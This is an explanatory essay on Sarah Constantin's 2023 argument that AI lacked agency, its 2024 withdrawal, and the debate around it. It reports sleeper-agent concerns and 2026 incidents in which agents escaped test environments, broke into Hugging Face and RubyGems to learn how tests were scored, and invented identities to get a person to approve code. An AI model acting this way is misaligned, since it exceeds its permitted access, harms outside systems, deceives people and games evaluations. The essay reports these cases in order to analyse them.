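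Mowshowitz lived in New York and said he was relying on Constantin's account, which he hoped was wrong. Raemon, who was then moving across the country to Berkeley, had a very different impression. On every visit, Raemon had felt "a palpable buzz" from people who treated saving the world as a normal thing to attempt. Constantin, as a resident, may have noticed different things than Raemon did as a regular visitor, and both relied only on personal impressions.

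Constantin has the stronger argument about standards. She pointed out that a neighbourhood where people raise families can't exclude a child who doesn't meet them. It can't easily exclude the child's parents either. Mowshowitz's milder requirement, sympathy with the mission, might work for adults deciding whether to move there, but it would be harder to apply to people who already have homes and friends there.

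Mowshowitz also disputed the evidence that rationalists are bad at outward-facing projects. The usual example was MetaMed, a failed medical research firm where he had worked. He discussed it in a comment under *The Craft and the Community*, a long critique of the rationalists by the organiser of a group house in Manchester. He admitted that the business idea had been "quite bad" and that he had made many mistakes. But most start-ups fail, so he thought it absurd to conclude from one failure that rationalists can't run companies. He was right, but Constantin's advice doesn't depend on MetaMed, because a team that can't turn down its members' friends is at a disadvantage anyway.

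### Evaluating grants

Constantin has since helped Alexander choose projects for ACX Grants, his program that funds work in science, medicine, policy and other fields. In the 2025 round, he funded 42 of 654 applications, with grants of $5,000 to $150,000. At the end of *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), he thanks Constantin and two others as the biology evaluators. The evaluators were volunteers who reviewed shortlisted proposals, discussed them with the rest of the team and helped settle the final list.

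Alexander wrote that he had turned down some good ideas because the team couldn't examine them deeply enough to feel comfortable, so he can fund more in fields where he has expert help. The funded biology projects included a way to make yeast produce protein drugs more efficiently and a start-up that uses AI to put biological datasets into a standard format, a version of the chore Constantin had described in her post on data integration. Alexander didn't publish which evaluator had judged which application.

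In *Ra*, Constantin wrote that giving money to one man to spend as he thinks best seems disturbing, while giving it to a permanent foundation seems respectable. She counted this among the intuitions that Ra distorts. ACX Grants resembles the first arrangement, since a named blogger gives away money on the advice of other named people and explains the choices in a blog post. Its weakness is that many of these people know each other. Two evaluators were involved in projects that won $50,000 each in 2025. Alexander disclosed both conflicts of interest and brought in an outside funder to share the cost.

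Constantin has also evaluated proposals for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term survival. In her 2026 post on grant-making, she wrote that the two programmes and her other experience of philanthropy had given her some idea of how her opinions differed from other evaluators'. She illustrated the post with the Six of Pentacles, a tarot card that shows a merchant holding scales and giving coins to beggars.

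## The argument that AI lacks agency, and its partial withdrawal

In April 2023 Constantin published "Why I Am Not An AI Doomer", an essay explaining why she didn't expect AI to kill everyone. She argued that a dangerous AI would have to be an agent and that the industry was not on course to build one. She withdrew much of the essay thirteen months later, a slower reversal than in 2017, when she took five days to withdraw part of her case against effective altruism. LessWrong readers had objected to almost every step of the AI argument, but the reasons she gave for changing her mind were mostly about how the industry works.

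### Why Constantin wasn't worried

People who fear an AI catastrophe usually imagine an AI that pursues its own goal and gets rid of humanity because people are in the way. Constantin agreed that building such an AI would be a terrible idea, and that alignment, the task of giving an AI goals people can live with, is hard. But such an AI would need agency, by which she meant the capacity to pursue goals persistently by reasoning about the effects of its actions, and she thought nobody knew how to build that.

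An agent needs a world model, an internal representation of how things are and how its actions would change them. Constantin illustrated what was missing with a chess engine trained on a single format for representing the game. Its knowledge generally won't transfer to a different format. Someone who learned chess on a wooden board can also play on a screen, because they have learned the game and not just one way of showing it.

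Agency also requires causal reasoning. To think "I need to do this to reach my goal", an agent has to compare what will happen if it acts with what will happen if it doesn't, and observation alone often isn't enough to tell. For example, a record of trees swaying on windy days doesn't show whether the wind moves the trees or the trees make the wind, but shaking a tree shows that it makes no wind. Robots could learn by intervening in this way, but Constantin didn't expect anyone to spend a lot of money on training them.

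Her last requirement was that an agent keep its goals through an ontology change, a change in the basic concepts it uses to describe the world. An engineer in 1800 might have wanted to stop caloric, the fluid heat was thought to consist of, from leaking out of a boiler. When physicists showed that no such fluid existed, the goal as stated stopped making sense, but the engineer could easily see that he still wanted the boiler to stay hot. Constantin thought nobody knew how to build a machine that could revise a goal in this way, or one that could "pursue goals coherently and persistently" at all.

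Constantin returned to the distinction between autopilot and effort from her GPT-2 essay in a passage that the blog Deep Dish later quoted. She described someone repairing a device who tries all the usual tricks without success, then stops, looks at it differently and sees that one part goes behind another. She considered this switch a different kind of thinking from trial and error.

Because an agent needs all these abilities, her conclusion would hold if machine learning failed to supply just one of them. But a missing ability delays AGI only while few people are looking for it, so she also had to make a claim about researchers. Most of them, she wrote, were rewarded professionally for quick, incremental improvements to neural networks. The advance would have to come from "rare maverick dreamer types" willing to work for years without recognition. Such people tend to publish their ideas,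 so one could find and talk to them. If the debate over AI didn't split into factions that hated each other, it might be possible to persuade a handful of people not to work too hard at getting their ideas noticed.

The post that introduced the essay on LessWrong, *[Link] Sarah Constantin*, summarised her as expecting AGI with agency to be more than ten years away.

### Objections on LessWrong

One reader called it easily the best article against near-term AGI they had seen and singled out the point about ontology change. Most of the discussion was more critical.

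A commenter pointed out that it isn't difficult to connect a chess-playing network to one that reads images, so that it can play from pictures of a board. Another replied that this makes two AIs, joined by code that someone had to write, and that the chess engine itself still can't read a picture. A third thought this didn't matter, because a single neuron has no goals about the world either, and specialised models might be like regions of a brain, which is intelligent only as a whole. The third commenter had the better argument, because being assembled from parts wouldn't make a dangerous system any less dangerous. The example is also dated, since leading models now handle both text and images.

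The first commenter also doubted that people have any innate grasp of causation, given how hard it is to explain its difference from correlation. Others replied that people can use an ability without being able to describe it, as when they catch a ball without solving the equations for its path. The first commenter then brought up a baseball player who wore odd socks because he had once played better in them. Such mistakes are consistent with Constantin's argument, which requires only that people can often identify causes correctly by intervening.

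In a more damaging reply, a commenter accepted her premise about robots but pointed out that AIs playing video games repeatedly act and see what follows, and that developers can produce this kind of data cheaply. Developers had already trained AIs on multiplayer games, and the commenter expected much more investment. AIs can therefore learn about cause and effect without waiting for robots, but what they learn in a game may not carry over to a laboratory, where nobody has programmed the rules.

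The longest exchange was about whether agency could be present without anyone noticing. One reader argued that an AI might have agency all along but show it only when a prompt called for it, when it would be too late to choose its goals carefully. Another objected that an AI doesn't gain agency just because a task requires it. If Constantin was right about current models, they would do the task badly. The first reader conceded that current models probably lacked agency, but thought that future ones would have it and that nobody could tell the difference by inspecting a network's weights. The reader added that someone who knows there is a cliff ahead in the dark shouldn't stride on as if it were miles away.

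Another commenter said the essay made them sad because it disputed only the timing of AGI and conceded that alignment was hard, when it should have done the reverse. They wrote that anyone who thought alignment was extremely hard would still have good reason to be very worried, even if they thought AGI was a long way off. I find a good answer to this only in the essay's ending. A delay is reassuring if people can use it, and Constantin had proposed using it to talk to the dreamers while there were still few of them.

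### Alexander and Mowshowitz on the same question

A month before Constantin's essay, Scott Alexander published *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) on Astral Codex Ten. He put the risk at about 33%. Like Constantin, he thought the AIs of the time had no coherent goals, and he described them as collections of heuristics. But he expected coherence to increase gradually as models improved, whereas she thought agency required something machine learning didn't yet have. They had disagreed in much the same way about GPT-2.

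Alexander based his optimism on the generations of AI that would come between those of 2023 and one able to kill everyone. Some would be as clever as the greatest human geniuses, and people could still get useful work out of them. Millions of copies might solve alignment or prepare defences before the dangerous system arrived. His main worry was that some would be sleeper agents, behaving well until they had an opportunity and meanwhile supplying convincing but wrong solutions. He thought humanity would probably die if AIs became fully coherent at an IQ of around 150, and would muddle through if this happened only at around 1,000.

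Zvi Mowshowitz saw the way language models work as less of an obstacle to agency. In a passage that Deep Dish quotes, he argues that a model has to simulate the world to predict text, and that because the world is full of goal-seeking beings, a sufficiently capable model should be able to imitate one. In April 2023 he also dismissed the idea that an AI's dependence on physical infrastructure would protect people, because an AI as clever as a human could persuade some people to build what it needed. He was more receptive to another of Constantin's posts that month, on the supply of data and computing power over the next decade, and agreed that developers would soon run into limits on both.

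### What Constantin gave up

In *Rethinking AI*, published on 24 May 2024, Constantin wrote that she no longer stood by the essay. She had based it mostly on her doubt that machine learning would acquire the "special sauce" of human intelligence, or even what an animal needs to survive. She now expected the industry to eventually build minds "fully intelligent in every sense that we are".

She was most embarrassed by her earlier view of robots. She had thought that training them in simulation worked poorly and that training them in the real world cost too much. She had also thought that a robot carrying its own AI chips couldn't compete on price with an ordinary industrial robot, and that even ordinary ones were common only in car and electronics factories. She saw no reason for anyone to bother when there was easy money to be made from chatbots. Then Figure AI raised $675 million from investors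 including Jeff Bezos, Nvidia and OpenAI, and Skild reportedly raised nearly $300 million for a general robotics model. Investors were willing to fund the attempt, which she had denied, though the robots may still not work.

She had also been wrong about researchers. She had assumed that departing from the prevailing approach would ruin a researcher's career, and that serious engineers regarded talk of AGI as science fiction. But Richard Sutton, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, had co-founded a company to build AGI, which showed that researchers with unorthodox approaches could get money and respect.

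Constantin traced both mistakes to a low opinion of people and institutions. She had taken nuclear power, molecular nanotechnology and gene therapy as evidence that valuable things can be possible and still not get done. But she hadn't considered selection. Even if most people are lazy and conformist, effective groups will be the ones that survive when whoever builds the most powerful technology stands to make a fortune. She now thought that only prohibition by force could permanently stop something lucrative enough. *Ra* had used OpenAI as an example of vague prestige, but by 2024 it was hard to describe the company that way.

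One of her examples doesn't support the change very well. She cited Tesla's decision to develop self-driving with cameras alone as a case of a company taking the harder route and succeeding. In 2024 Tesla's system still needed a driver ready to take over, while Waymo's cars, which use laser sensors, were already carrying passengers without a driver.

The revision also removed the hopeful ending of the 2023 essay. Constantin had believed that anyone insightful enough to get beyond existing methods would see that building a superintelligence was a catastrophically bad idea. She had since met people who seemed to have the insight and wanted to build one anyway. Well-funded companies full of such people are much harder to talk out of a project than a few isolated theorists might have been. Even so, she wrote that she didn't feel worried and that she mostly sympathized with AI developers over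 activists calling for regulation.

### Experiment as a limit

Constantin still believed that mastering the physical world requires interacting with it. She doubted that papers, manuals and diagrams contain enough information for an AI to invent things that work on the first try. She thought a language model trained only on digital data would not invent molecular nanotechnology, the weapon Alexander considered most useful to an AI trying to kill everyone. She was willing to bet that no drug would enter clinical trials without some test in a dish or test tube before the animal tests, however good programs such as AlphaFold became at predicting protein shapes.

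The bet is a poor test of her view because regulators and investors would probably insist on such experiments even if an AI's predictions were excellent. A better test is whether laboratory work becomes more of a bottleneck as AI speeds up the rest of research. If a model can propose a hundred hypotheses in an afternoon and a laboratory can check only a few a month, her view implies that untested ideas will pile up.

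Proteins are a harder case for Constantin. AI models now design new proteins, which researchers make and test in the laboratory. Some designs work without a long series of failed prototypes, something her wording seems to rule out. But nobody can know which designs work without making them, and a protein that binds to its target still needs much more work to become a drug.

Needing experiments slows an AI down, but this doesn't keep people safe if they run the experiments themselves and give the AI the results, as laboratories now routinely do. Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom* reproduces a debate about how much the delay matters. One speaker argued that a person with a computer can already generate ideas quickly, but that finding out why people sleep, for instance, will still require volunteers and equipment. The other replied that people still do most creative thinking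 at human speed. The blogger sided with the second speaker and became more doubtful that the need for experiments would slow an AI down severely. He thought an AI that knew the contents of every book could do a lot of useful thinking between experiments.

### Agents in 2026

In 2024 Constantin also still believed that there was something special about agency. She didn't fully understand it, but thought humans and other mammals clearly had it. It might include awareness of one's own existence, and an AI might need that awareness before it could reliably protect itself or accumulate resources. She thought no model of the time had it. One reader commented that language models resembled the part of the reader's own mind that could hold a conversation while half asleep, but could do no maths and remembered nothing afterwards. The resemblance frightened this reader, because models were already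 superhuman at what that part did and might lack only a breakthrough in agency.

The independent evaluator METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that hundreds of OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents had acted together outside their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They apparently did this mainly to learn how the test was scored. This is agency by Constantin's own definition, because the agents pursued a goal through several steps and chose actions for their expected effects.

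Her 2024 statement was about the models of 2024, so the incident doesn't refute it. The incident is much stronger evidence against her 2023 essay, which gave reasons to expect a long wait, because AI systems were pursuing goals in this way little more than three years later. Some of her requirements remain untested. Breaking into a computer system doesn't require new basic concepts, so it provides no evidence on whether an agent's goals would survive an ontology change. The agents' apparent motive also didn't involve staying in existence or gaining power for its own sake.

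### Three open questions

Constantin had long thought speculation about superintelligent machines was harmless but probably useless. Once she expected people to build them, she wanted to know what would follow, and admitted she hadn't thought much about it. She listed three questions and described herself as "a friendly time traveler from 2013 or so".

She wanted to know how likely it was that a nonhuman mind would have goals incompatible with human life. She would count some successors to humanity as a good outcome, provided they were as worthy as our distant descendants would be. She remarked that a modern Westerner finds a *Star Trek* android easier to sympathise with than Genghis Khan.

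LessWrong writers use the term "wrapper-mind" for an AI that uses all its intelligence to pursue one fixed goal. Constantin also wondered whether the rigidity that made such a mind deadly might make it ineffective in the real world. Her earlier point about ontology change gives one reason to think so, because a goal that can't be reinterpreted may become meaningless as the AI learns more. This is only weak reassurance, because an AI could do a lot of damage before its goal became meaningless, or be flexible about everything except the part of its goal that harms people.

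She also asked what people select for when they train AIs and buy AI products. Natural selection shaped human brains, and in a similar way developers and customers now decide which models survive. If they prefer helpful and safe ones, AI might be friendly by default. The Hugging Face incident is a reason for doubt. Developers also select models that score well on tests, and agents that break into another company's systems to find out how a test is scored have learned the wrong goal.

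In 2024 Constantin thought that any advance knowledge of how AGI would turn out must come from a priori reasoning, which she trusted less than evidence. She was too pessimistic about evidence, because the behaviour of today's agents bears directly on her third question, even though they aren't superintelligent.

### Later use of the essay, and a post on the law

People kept recommending the original essay after the withdrawal. In 2025 Deep Dish credited it with starting its writer's interest in agency. He was a former doomer who had been persuaded by Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* around 2016. He also linked to Constantin's second thoughts, but went further than she had. He argued that a language model can't become an agent because it loses nothing by making a mistake, whereas even an amoeba works to keep its internal chemistry within limits and dies if it fails.

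Several of his readers replied that reinforcement learning would produce agency because agency is useful for the tasks companies want done, just as evolution had produced it in animals. Others pointed out that an AI that only imitates a goal-seeking agent can do the same harm as a real one. Deep Dish answered that agents still struggled to order a burrito, and that success at chess or coding, where a computer can check the result, might not extend to messier work. He admitted that his view was more like a strong hunch than a proof. The 2026 incidents favour his readers' view, since the agents involved did not need a body chemistry to defend.

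Constantin returned to AI agents in autumn 2026, in a post about how the law applies when they break out of their test environments and attack other systems. Her examples included Hugging Face and RubyGems, which distributes software packages, and she treated the escapes as already familiar. She said Claude had done most of the research and invited legal experts to correct it.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler has outlined some possible legal claims for companies' lawyers. Breach of a platform's terms may be the easiest claim to bring. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and state laws on computer trespass may also be relevant to the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, because both involved real outside systems. In one case, agents invented identities to try to get a person to approve code, which raises the separate issue of misrepresentation. The Act generally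 requires that someone intended the unauthorised access. A court can't put an AI agent on trial, so it would have to ask what the developer intended or knew, even if the agent chose the target.
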